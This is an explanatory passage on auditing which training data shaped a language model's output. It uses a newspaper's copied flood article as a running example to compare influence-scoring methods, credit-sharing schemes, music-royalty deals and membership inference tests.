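Running time depends on the software as well as the method. Bergson's version of EK-FAC took about ten times as long as dattri-LLM's on the two smaller models, though this comparison comes from the developers of the faster library. The MAGIC failures don't contradict Quirke and colleagues' run on a 7-billion-weight model, because an adapter has far fewer weights to trace than the full model.

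The test data amounted to only about 65,000 tokens, far fewer than a real search would cover. In Liu and colleagues' speed tests on four H200 chips, EK-FAC with projection processed about 84 passages of 512 tokens per second for a 7-billion-weight model. At that speed, searching 10 million passages would take 33 hours. Searching as much text as Olmo 2 trained on would take about 3.4 years, or 12 days on 400 chips if the work divided perfectly. For a model with 110 billion weights, the speed fell to 5.6 passages per second, at which searching 10 million passages would take three weeks. These estimates are rough because each timed run covered only 512 passages and included the fitting. Searching the full corpus of a mid-sized model is probably within reach of a well-funded regulator but not a local newspaper.

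### The auditor's choices

The auditor first decides which part of the answer to trace. Scoring only the 14 words, given the question and the words before them, makes more sense than scoring all 120, which would mix the bakery sentence with ordinary prose that thousands of documents support. If the complaint concerns a trait such as hostility, the auditor can trace a rating of the answers instead of the probability of particular words.

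**Pre-training or finetuning data.** Finetuning datasets are small enough for the more exact methods, and an auditor who has the starting model and the data can repeat the finetuning and save checkpoints. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen usually release only the final weights, which, as Quirke and colleagues note, rules out MAGIC and SOURCE for the pre-training of those models. The flood article most likely entered during pre-training, so the auditor would need EK-FAC or projected gradients. Even then, the scores may come from a different model than the one that gave the answer. Grosse and colleagues traced a finetuned assistant's answers through the weights of smaller, purely pre-trained models. Their scores can help explain how a response became possible, but not why the finished assistant produced it instead of another.

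**Whole documents or passages.** A long web page may contain only one relevant sentence. EK-FAC can divide a passage's score among its tokens, which helps an auditor find that sentence. Grosse and colleagues warn, however, that a token's share doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because the share also reflects the surrounding words. Yu and colleagues found that averaging over a whole document can obscure the few tokens that matter.

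They also identified a problem that could affect the Courier. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the model gives the correct word a higher probability. If training on 41 copies of the article has led the model to predict a word with 99% probability, the gradient for that word is only 1% as large as under an alternative loss based on the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The article could therefore score low because the model learned it so well. Switching to the alternative loss moved one relevant document from 582nd out of 1,000 to first. But the new scores no longer follow from the leave-one-out derivation, so an auditor should use them to rank documents, not to state how much each one changed the output.

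**One checkpoint or many.** Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. An auditor with a single output to trace and a cooperative developer could run MAGIC on the finetuning data. An auditor with hundreds of outputs would do better to store projected gradients from the final model, because tracing each additional output then takes little compute.

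Scoring only the 41 pages found by phrase search, rather than the full corpus, would take seconds once the software had fitted the curvature, but it would miss any influential documents outside the list, such as a rewritten version of the article. Grosse and colleagues tried shortlists of the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with each output. They found that these missed some of the most interesting cases, in which a model had learned from text that was on a theme related to the output but shared little of its wording.

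A random sample avoids this bias. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most of the outputs they studied, a random sample of about 5 million passages would contain as many highly influential passages as a shortlist did. That is enough for studying how a model generalises, but a sample will probably miss any particular article. Even a sample of 10 million passages is only about 0.1% of a corpus the size of Olmo 2's, so the chance that it includes any of the 41 flood pages is between 4% and 5%. An auditor who can't score the full corpus should score both the 41 pages and a large random sample. If many unrelated passages in the sample score as high as the pages do, the pages' scores are weak evidence that the article shaped the answer.

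## How far influence scores can be trusted

An influence score is a prediction about a training run nobody has done. If the Courier's own page gets a high score for the bakery sentence, a model trained without that page should be less likely to write the sentence. Retraining a large model to check this is too expensive, so researchers test attribution methods on small models or use checks that need less computation on larger ones. An auditor has to decide how far the results apply to the model in dispute.

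### Retraining on random subsets

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK. Researchers compute it as follows:

1. They draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, half of the documents.
2. They train new models on each subset, several times with different random settings, and average the log probability that these models give to a chosen output.
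3. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of the documents in it. The sum is the attribution method's prediction.
4. They rank the subsets by prediction and by actual result, calculate the correlation between the two rankings, and average it over many outputs.

A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. If a method predicts the order A, B, C, D for four subsets and the retrained models give A, C, B, D, the correlation is 0.8.

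*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets. With five training runs on each, that makes 500 models, so researchers mostly apply the test to small ones. Even five runs may be too few, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show. Models trained on the same subset differ by chance, and this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero:

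measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Here *R* is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. In an image-recognition test, λ was 3.43, so with five runs a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.46. In a test with GPT-2, λ was 0.39, and the same true correlation would be measured as about 0.58. A low score can therefore reflect noisy retraining instead of a poor method. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

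Even if a method scored high on this test, the Courier would learn little about its own case. A random half of the training data has about a one in 2.2 trillion chance of leaving out all 41 pages with the flood article. In practice, every retrained model would have been trained on the article, so the test can't show whether a method predicts what happens without it. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the influence scores are the right size. Doubling them all would leave it unchanged, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't justify saying that a page doubled the probability of a sentence.

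Researchers can more directly test methods that follow the training path. Deng and colleagues checked their AdamW version of unrolling against actual replays of the run with one example left out of a single step. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.84 at a low learning rate and 0.73 at a rate ten times as high. A version that assumed plain gradient descent reached only 0.48 and 0.37. For Llama 3.2 1B, the AdamW version reached 0.67 at the lowest rate they tried but only 0.28 at a rate twelve times as high. The same method can therefore range from fairly reliable to poor across finetuning runs, and an auditor needs the training settings to judge how far to trust its scores.

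### Stating a fact and causing an answer

Two other checks don't require retraining. The first uses facts whose supporting documents are known and tests whether a method ranks those documents near the top. The second, called a tail-patch, trains the finished model for one more step on a top-ranked document and measures whether the answer becomes more likely.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied both checks to TrackStar. For each of 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in, they ranked all 365 million passages in the model's training data with TrackStar and again with BM25, a search formula that does not use the model.

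| Result | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage among the first ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one step on a top-ten passage | 0.83 percentage points | 2.11 percentage points |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had a larger effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

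Many of the passages TrackStar ranked highly could have helped the model guess correctly. For example, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia. Other results look like noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. TrackStar's rankings included more supporting passages as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between influence and support may be smaller in today's largest models.

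The retrieval check assumes that the documents stating a fact caused the model to state it, which is what an investigator wants to establish. The tail-patch avoids that assumption, but it measures the effect of adding a document to a finished model. If the model has already learned the bakery sentence from 41 pages, training it on one of them again will change little, even if it would never have produced the sentence without them. A small tail-patch effect for the Courier's page would therefore not be evidence that the article had no influence.

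### What the top-ranked documents contain

In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues reported an experiment in *Under the Influence* that began by establishing where a model had learned something. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on all their data and another on the same data without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model learned it, those sentences had probably taught it, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. The models resembled GPT-2 and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

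The results depended heavily on which property was tested. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the tested pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the best figure for the largest model was 30%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. These figures are favourable because the methods could compare a correct sentence with an incorrect version of it, and an auditor will often have no such pair.

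For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact contained only one of the two names in the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to the rescaling that gives every gradient the same length, which puts great weight on a single name in a very short text. But Chang and colleagues found that without this rescaling, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest.

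A sentence that mentions only one of the two names in a fact can still help a model learn it, since a model may learn about a country partly from separate mentions of its cities. The retraining results support this. The full Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its data. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained a new model without the sentences that mentioned both names, and without many that mentioned one, it lost only 261 of those facts. It apparently learned many of the others from indirect evidence. The models were small and each was trained only once, so these proportions may not hold for commercial models.

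### When methods disagree

Another study from November 2026, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), tested whether different methods would give an auditor the same answer. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and shared words. They finetuned seven base models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

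They then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on embeddings. Correlations between the full rankings were also low across families, and negligible between gradient-based and embedding-based methods.

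The choice of method can therefore decide the result, although Schoenegger and Roth didn't compare the scores with retraining and so didn't show which family is right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim. The Courier's expert could choose BM25, which would give a high score to any page containing the bakery sentence. The developer's expert could choose a gradient method that gives low scores to text the model has learned well. A court or regulator could limit this by requiring both sides to name their methods and settings before they see any scores, and to disclose every method they tried.

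### Forty-one copies

Yu and colleagues measured how repetition affects the scores by varying the number of documents that taught the model each invented fact. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the correct documents and EK-FAC recovered 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Adding documents that imitated the form of the question but described something else reduced TRAK's recovery to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 still performed well, helped by distinctive names in the invented facts.

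Some of this loss was avoidable. Using the loss function based on odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The change of loss function also helped in a test with real facts, where Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The deletion reduced the model's accuracy by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with the new ones, so the new scores had found documents that mattered more. Yu and colleagues still advise caution in using attribution for copyright or credit.

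Better scores can't remove the whole problem, because repetition also affects the true leave-one-out result. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model writes the bakery sentence if at least one of the 41 pages was in its training data, and otherwise doesn't. Let *z*₁ be 1 if the first page was in the data and 0 if it wasn't, and so on for the other pages. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for interchangeable sources like these:

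outcome = 1 − (1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂) … (1 − *z*₄₁)

With all 41 pages, every bracket is 0 and the outcome is 1. Without the Courier's page, one bracket becomes 1, but the other 40 are still 0, so the product is 0 and the outcome is still 1. The page's leave-one-out effect is therefore zero, and the same is true of each copy. Without any of the 41 pages, every bracket is 1 and the outcome drops to 0. A real model's probabilities would change more gradually, so the individual effects would be close to zero, not exactly zero.

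Adding up the 41 scores would give zero, even though the pages together accounted for the whole effect. Fixed scores, one per page, cannot avoid this kind of error because a page's effect depends on which other pages are present. Heidari and colleagues instead train models on different combinations of document groups and fit a function that allows for this dependence. In an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups, the function's prediction error was 89% lower than that of a model that only added up scores. The gain was smaller when they finetuned a model on facts, where the function explained about 67% of the variation in results, compared with 58% for adding up scores.

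This takes hundreds of training runs and works on groups of pages rather than billions of separate ones. In the Courier case, an auditor could more simply find the copies with a phrase search, treat them as one document, and estimate the effect of removing them together. If the article was in the finetuning data, the auditor could check the estimate by repeating the finetuning without the copies.

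### Dividing the credit

The combined effect of the 41 pages doesn't determine how much credit each deserves. The Shapley value gives each document the average change it causes when the documents are added to the training data one at a time in random order. These values always add up to the documents' total effect, but leave-one-out effects often don't.

For the bakery sentence, the first of the 41 pages to arrive gets all the credit. Each page is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/41 of the credit on average, or about 2.4%. The rule gives less intuitive results when an answer needs different kinds of sources. For example, the claim that the river rose a metre above its previous record needs both the Courier's article and the government table.

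| What the answer requires | Courier page's leave-one-out effect | Sum of all leave-one-out effects | Courier page's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 41 pages | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| All 41 pages | 100% | 4,100% | 2.4% |
| The Courier's page and the table, with no copies in the data | 100% | 200% | 50% |
| Any one of the 41 pages, and the table | 0% | 100% | 0.06% |

In the last row, the table gets the credit unless it arrives before all 41 pages, which happens in one of every 42 orders. The table's value is therefore 41/42, about 98%, and the pages share the remaining 1/42. Copying has cut the newspaper's share from half to less than a thousandth, although its reporting is just as necessary as before. Someone who owned all 40 copying sites would earn 40 times as much as the Courier.

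Treating the article and its copies as one source would give the newspaper back its half. Someone would then have to decide who owns the article, and authorship can't be calculated from the model.

### Paying contributors by influence

Several researchers and companies have proposed paying creators according to their influence on a model's outputs. Wührl and colleagues discuss a proposal to set payments with Shapley values. The cost of the retraining this requires may fall, but deciding what the payments are for is a harder problem. Even if the Courier alone discovered the crack in the flood wall, an influence method might give much of the money to pages that merely mention the town. That would be appropriate if the aim were to pay for any effect on the model, but not if it were to reward reporting.

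Wührl and colleagues argue that creators, users and companies should negotiate the purpose first. Depending on the purpose, payment or credit could follow any of their three criteria: similarity, causal influence or use in any capacity. When an output has many possible sources, they suggest four principles for choosing among them:

- Rare material deserves credit more than common phrases do.
- The oldest source comes first, so that nobody gains by making copies.
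- A source has a stronger claim if the output also shares its wider context, such as a similar plot.
- If too many candidates remain, chance decides which appear at the top.

The second principle would give the Courier all the credit for the bakery sentence instead of 2.4%. But it depends on reliable publication dates, and a copying site could backdate its page.

Wührl and colleagues describe one agreement that avoids estimating influence on training. ProRata, which runs an AI answer service, has a deal with an organisation that represents 99% of Denmark's news industry. Attribution is based on the articles the system retrieves while answering. The financial terms are not public, but on its website ProRata promises content partners 50% of revenue. A similar deal would pay the Courier for retrieved articles, but not for a sentence the model had learned in training.

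The music industry has gone further towards paying according to influence. In September 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM licensed songs to Songfox, a start-up whose users generate music with AI. TechCentral.ie's *Swedish music rights organisation strikes deal to compensate artists* (2025) reported that Songfox would use attribution software from another company, Sureel. RouteNote described the first phase as a pilot with a limited number of works.

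STIM divides payment for training equally among all works covered by the licence. Payment for generated music is meant to go to the works that influenced it, according to the attribution software. If attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM will divide this money according to how the service used the works in its training data. The equal split needs no influence scores, and unauthorised copies of a song shouldn't earn a share, because STIM pays for works, not files. But the equal split pays the same for a song that shaped thousands of outputs as for one that shaped none.

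*STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, an announcement published by CISAC, the international confederation of rights societies, states that each output "can be traced back to the human-created works that influenced it". STIM's own explanation is more cautious and calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method". STIM requires monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology, but its explanation reports no error rate and no comparison with retraining. Sureel's scores may measure influence, but on this evidence nobody has publicly shown that they do.

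CISAC also describes the attribution technology as neutral. AInauten's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI*, a short news summary, reports that Warner Music Group has since acquired Sureel. If so, a company that owns many songs also owns the software that could be used to set how much each song earns, which makes independent tests more important.

Canada's rights society, SOCAN, announced a similar partnership with the start-up Musical AI in July 2026. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), the software will produce reports that can be used in royalty calculations, and the partners will test further tools. The headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) describes payment as eventual.

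A convincing list of songs isn't enough to validate software that traces generated music to its training data. Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues showed 26 people the training songs most similar to a piece of generated music in *AI-tribution* (2026), and the participants responded very positively. But the tool measures similarity, and listeners can't hear whether a similar song actually affected the model.

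A small licensed catalogue would allow a better test. The company could retrain its model without one composer's works, including every copy and alternative recording, and compare the new outputs with the old. It could repeat this for a sample of composers, with several runs for each to allow for chance. The results would show whether the composers who receive the most money are the ones whose absence changes the music most.

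## Testing from outside whether a text was in the training data

Phrase search and influence scores both need the training data, which a newspaper rarely has. But the Courier has its own article and some access to the model, which is all that membership inference needs. This method checks whether the model predicts the article unusually well, since a model that does may have trained on it.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied such tests as a privacy problem. An outsider who can show that someone's record was in a hospital's dataset learns that the person was a patient there. Researchers therefore call the tests "attacks", even when a copyright owner runs them. They call texts in the training data "members" and all other texts "non-members".

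### The hypothesis and the score

Zhang and colleagues define the test with a thought experiment. The developer has collected the Courier's article and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The newspaper computes a score from the model's behaviour on the article and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the chance that the score passes the threshold when the model was trained without the article.

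The simplest score is the model's average loss on the text. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model gives the words "then the bridge to Milton" the probabilities 0.6, 0.8, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.01. The loss is 1.91. If training on the article has raised the probability of "Milton" to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.23. A real test would use hundreds of tokens, but a low loss is hard to interpret at any length because some texts are easy to predict without training on them. A routine weather forecast that was not in the training data may have a lower loss than a poem that was.

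Min-K% Prob averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens, usually the lowest 20%, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability. In the five-word example, the lowest 20% is one word. The score is log 0.01, or −4.6, before training on the article. After training, "bridge" is the least likely word, and the score rises to −3.0.

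Another way to allow for difficulty is to compare the model with others. A ratio test divides the loss by the loss of a reference model. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini and colleagues' 2021 paper, uses many reference models, also called shadow models. The investigator trains some with the article and some without it, records each one's loss on the article, and fits a bell curve to each group. The score is:

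likelihood ratio = (height of the "with" curve at the target model's loss) / (height of the "without" curve there)

Suppose the losses centre on 2.9 for models trained with the article and 3.1 for models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.95, the ratio is about 2.7, meaning that this loss is that many times as likely if the model trained on the article as if it did not.

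| Test | Score | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average loss on the text | Token probabilities |
| Min-K% Prob | Average log probability of the least likely tokens | Token probabilities |
| Ratio | Loss divided by a reference model's loss | Token probabilities from both models |
| LiRA | Likelihood of the loss with the text, divided by its likelihood without | Token probabilities, similar training data, the training method, and computing power for tens or hundreds of models |

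Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so a test with a fairly high AUC can still identify very few members at a low false positive rate.

Some interfaces return only text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) tested whether a model's written answers show that it has learned about a particular person or organisation. For people, the AUC reached 0.97. This does not establish that a particular text was in the training data, because a model could have learned about the Courier's reporter from other newspapers. The paper's theoretical analysis also assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone missing from its training data.

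### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the Courier runs it on 10,000 articles, of which 5% were in the training data. The test flags 50 of the 500 articles that were in the data and 95 of the 9,500 that weren't. Only 50 of the 145 flagged articles, or about 34%, were in the training data.

The same calculation works for a single article if the 5% is the probability of membership before the test. In terms of odds:

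odds after the test = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here the odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19. If the prior probability were 50%, the same result would raise it to about 91%. An expert who reports a "99% specific" test without discussing the prior has therefore left out information needed to calculate the probability that the text was in the training data.

The flood article has a higher prior probability of having been in the training data than a random article, because the model has already written 14 of its words. But the newspaper would be counting this evidence twice if the expert scored the bakery sentence itself, since a low loss would largely repeat what the answer already showed, that the model is likely to produce the sentence. It would be better to score the rest of the article.

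A negative result from this test means almost nothing. It lowers the probability of membership from 5% to about 4.6%.

### Why the early tests seemed to work

To evaluate a membership test, researchers need some texts they know were in the training data and some they know were not. For commercial models, they often chose these texts by date. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 as members and pages on events after the start of 2023 as non-members. The best published test identified 43.2% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%.

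Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell the two groups apart without using any model. Looking for dates in the text was enough to catch 52.3% of the members. A simple classifier that examined only which words a page contained caught 94.7%. They beat the best reported result on all eight benchmarks they examined, including these five:

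| Benchmark | Measure | Best published test | Test that ignored the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
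| arXiv papers, one month against the next | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The published tests may also have detected some membership in the training data, but these benchmarks can't show whether they did. A score that responds only to old dates or an older style will separate members from non-members just as well.

The last row comes from a 2024 review of the field by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues, who tried to remove the time gap by comparing papers from February 2023 with papers from March. But the March papers were still about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. Das and colleagues narrowly beat the review's best test by looking for words that were more common in the February papers, such as "speaker-dependent".

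The MIMIR benchmark, from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), avoids most of this problem. It uses the Pile, a public dataset whose creators had set some text aside for testing, so both groups came from the same sources. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the tests barely beat chance on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The models had seen most of their huge training data only about once, and many non-members closely resembled members.

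MIMIR still included non-members that shared up to 80% of their 13-token sequences with the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lowered the limit to 20% and matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier given only the words then scored 0.50, the same as chance. Of 18 membership tests on Olmo 2 models, the best had an average AUC of 0.68. One of the best tests was also among the simplest: it divides the loss by the compressed size of the text. It scored 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training, where maths problems were especially easy to detect, but only 0.59 on pre-training data, where a news article would most likely be. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

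*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for investigators who have the model's weights. The test trains the model for one step to make a text less likely, then measures how much the model's internal state changes. Ranjan and colleagues report that it does much better than other tests. But their examples of text outside the training data were either facts from after the model's pre-training or questions paired with wrong answers. A test that only distinguished familiar, true answers from new or false ones could therefore also have scored well.

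### Stronger tests on larger models

Weak results could mean that the tests were poor or that training leaves little trace. LiRA is a much stronger test than loss or Min-K%, but for years nobody tried it on sizeable language models because it requires training so many reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 for each attack.

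When the models had seen each text once and were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. However, a model with 140 million weights reached 0.753 after one pass over about a seventh of the data that the rule prescribes, and making two passes over half as much data raised a small model's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Verdicts on many texts could also change when the model was retrained with the data in a different order.

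Hayes and colleagues knew the training method, and they drew both the texts used in training and the texts left out at random from one dataset. These conditions are close to the best an investigator could have, and the Courier would have neither with a commercial model.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to the ideal experiment. The researchers repeated the middle stage of Olmo 2 1B's training, which covers 50 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the data with their own documents. They had 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. Ai2's released model, trained without the insertions, served as an almost perfect reference.

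In 4,832 pairs where the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, insertion had a real but tiny effect. Each token of an inserted document became about 2.2% more probable on average, compared with its partner, and the inserted document showed the larger gain in 85% of pairs. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the main test identified only 3.8% of members, and a version that allowed for random variation within each document identified 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised these figures to 16.5% and 31.4%, with much of the gain coming from short posts on question-and-answer sites. For long scientific papers, the main test still identified only 5.5%.

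The test detects texts much more often when the training data contains several copies of them. In experiments by Banaei and colleagues, it detected about 14% of scientific papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. The flood article, which appears on 41 pages, might therefore be much easier to detect than most of the Courier's work. But a positive result could not show that the Courier's own page was in the data.

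The experiment also revealed a source of false accusations. Scientific papers that the researchers had not inserted became more probable too, because the model had trained on similar papers. They gained about 0.042 in log probability per token, more than the extra 0.023 from inserting a paper itself. If a developer had trained a model on many other reports of the flood, the model could therefore assign a high probability to the Courier's article without having trained on it. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already argued in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that an accused company could exploit this in court by showing that the expert's test also flags texts that closely resemble the training texts.

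### A judge, a prosecutor and an accused

A developer who expects a membership test can also reword the training data beforehand. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute involving a prosecutor, a developer and a judge. The prosecutor has a text, can query the model, and claims that the developer trained on the text. The developer controls the training data and may have reworded it. The judge can't see the data and has to decide by setting a threshold for the test score. Ertan and colleagues argue that a test is reliable enough for this purpose only if rewording the training text without changing its meaning leaves the score nearly the same.

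They finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on members from five of MIMIR's collections, with three passes over the data. They then repeated the finetuning on reworded versions of the same texts. Software called SAGE had a language model rewrite each text several times, then chose the rewrite that best kept the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. A harsher variant, SAGE-R, also removed headings, names, numbers and dates. The prosecutor always tested the original text.

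The table shows results averaged over the five collections for models in which only a small adapter was trained. "Caught" is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test | AUC, original text | AUC, SAGE | AUC, SAGE-R | Caught, original text | Caught, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Zlib (loss divided by compressed size) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
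| Lowercase (compares the text with a lower-case copy) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| Min-K% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Min-K%++ (adjusts for the model's uncertainty at each word) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| ReCall (adds other text in front) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| CON-ReCall (a variant of ReCall) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Ratio | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 17.2% | 5.8% |
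| Bag-of-Words (ignores the model) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Bag-of-Words is a control. Its score near 0.5 indicates that the two groups had similar vocabulary, so the other tests were probably responding to the finetuning. Only the ratio test did well, and rewording the text removed much of its advantage. With a prior of 5%, a positive result from the ratio test would mean a 48% chance of membership if the developer had used the original text, or 23% if it had used the SAGE version.

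Ertan and colleagues argue that the models had kept the content even though the tests no longer detected it. Their evidence is thin. Other language models graded answers to questions about the texts, and the average grade was 47.8 before finetuning, 49.5 after finetuning on the originals and 52.8 after finetuning on the SAGE versions. The reworded data clearly did no harm, but the grade rose so little after finetuning on the originals that it can't show much about what the models learned. Rewording also didn't always hide the data. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the tests' AUCs remained between 0.7 and 0.8.

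If the developer trained only on a paraphrase of the Courier's article, a negative result is correct, because the article's exact words were not in the training data. The test can't be used to decide whether the developer still used the article in a way that matters to copyright, which is a legal question.

Finetuning results probably overstate how well tests work on pre-training data. In this experiment, the model was trained three times on a small set of texts, at the very end of its training. In pre-training, an article may appear only once among trillions of tokens, with much more training after it. Banaei and colleagues followed documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the middle stage and found that at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end. A test that catches 17% of texts after finetuning should therefore catch fewer after pre-training, unless the article appears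 many times in the data. Later finetuning removes little of what remains, since about 89% of the average effect in the same study survived Ai2's full post-training recipe.

The effect of paraphrasing is harder to extend from finetuning to pre-training. A model pre-trained on only one rewording of an article would presumably be even harder to test, but rewording a whole pre-training corpus would cost a developer much more than rewording a finetuning set. In the Courier's case, the developer would also have to find and reword the 40 copies.

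### The missing false positive rate

All the rates above come from experiments in which researchers knew the training data. Outsiders have no such rate for a large commercial model, which is why Zhang and colleagues say that membership tests cannot prove that a model was trained on a text. Outsiders would need to know how often models trained without a particular article would pass the test for that article. They have only one model, so they usually run the test on many other articles instead.

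These two rates can be very different. Zhang and colleagues imagine an article on which half of all models trained without it would have a low loss by chance, while every other unseen article always has a high loss. The newspaper tests the other articles and reports a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for its article is 50%.

Choosing the comparison articles is also difficult. Articles published after the model's training ended are certainly non-members, but they differ from the older articles in date and subject, as in WikiMIA. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but then the newspaper can test only articles from those few weeks. The developer may have last collected the Courier's website a year earlier, in which case none of the tested articles were in the data, even if thousands of older ones were.

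A third possibility is to compare the published article with drafts that the newspaper never released. The drafts are less polished, and other sites could quote only the published version. Suppose a draft said the water took the shop first, the published version said the bakery, and other sites quoted the published version. A model trained on those sites, but not on the article, would still assign "bakery" a higher probability than "shop". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the comparison detects the article's effect on the rest of the web as well as its presence in the training data.

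This argument is convincing for a newspaper facing a closed model, but "cannot prove" is too strong for other uses. A regulator who obtains a developer's code and data could train reference models, at least for finetuning. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as useful as the exact one. A weak test can also help an investigator decide which records to request, since a false positive at that stage wastes only time.

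### Testing a collection of articles

Dataset inference tests whether a whole collection of texts was in the training data. Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2024, combining several scores for each text. *Excess Separability* describes testing a collection as a much easier statistical problem than testing one text.

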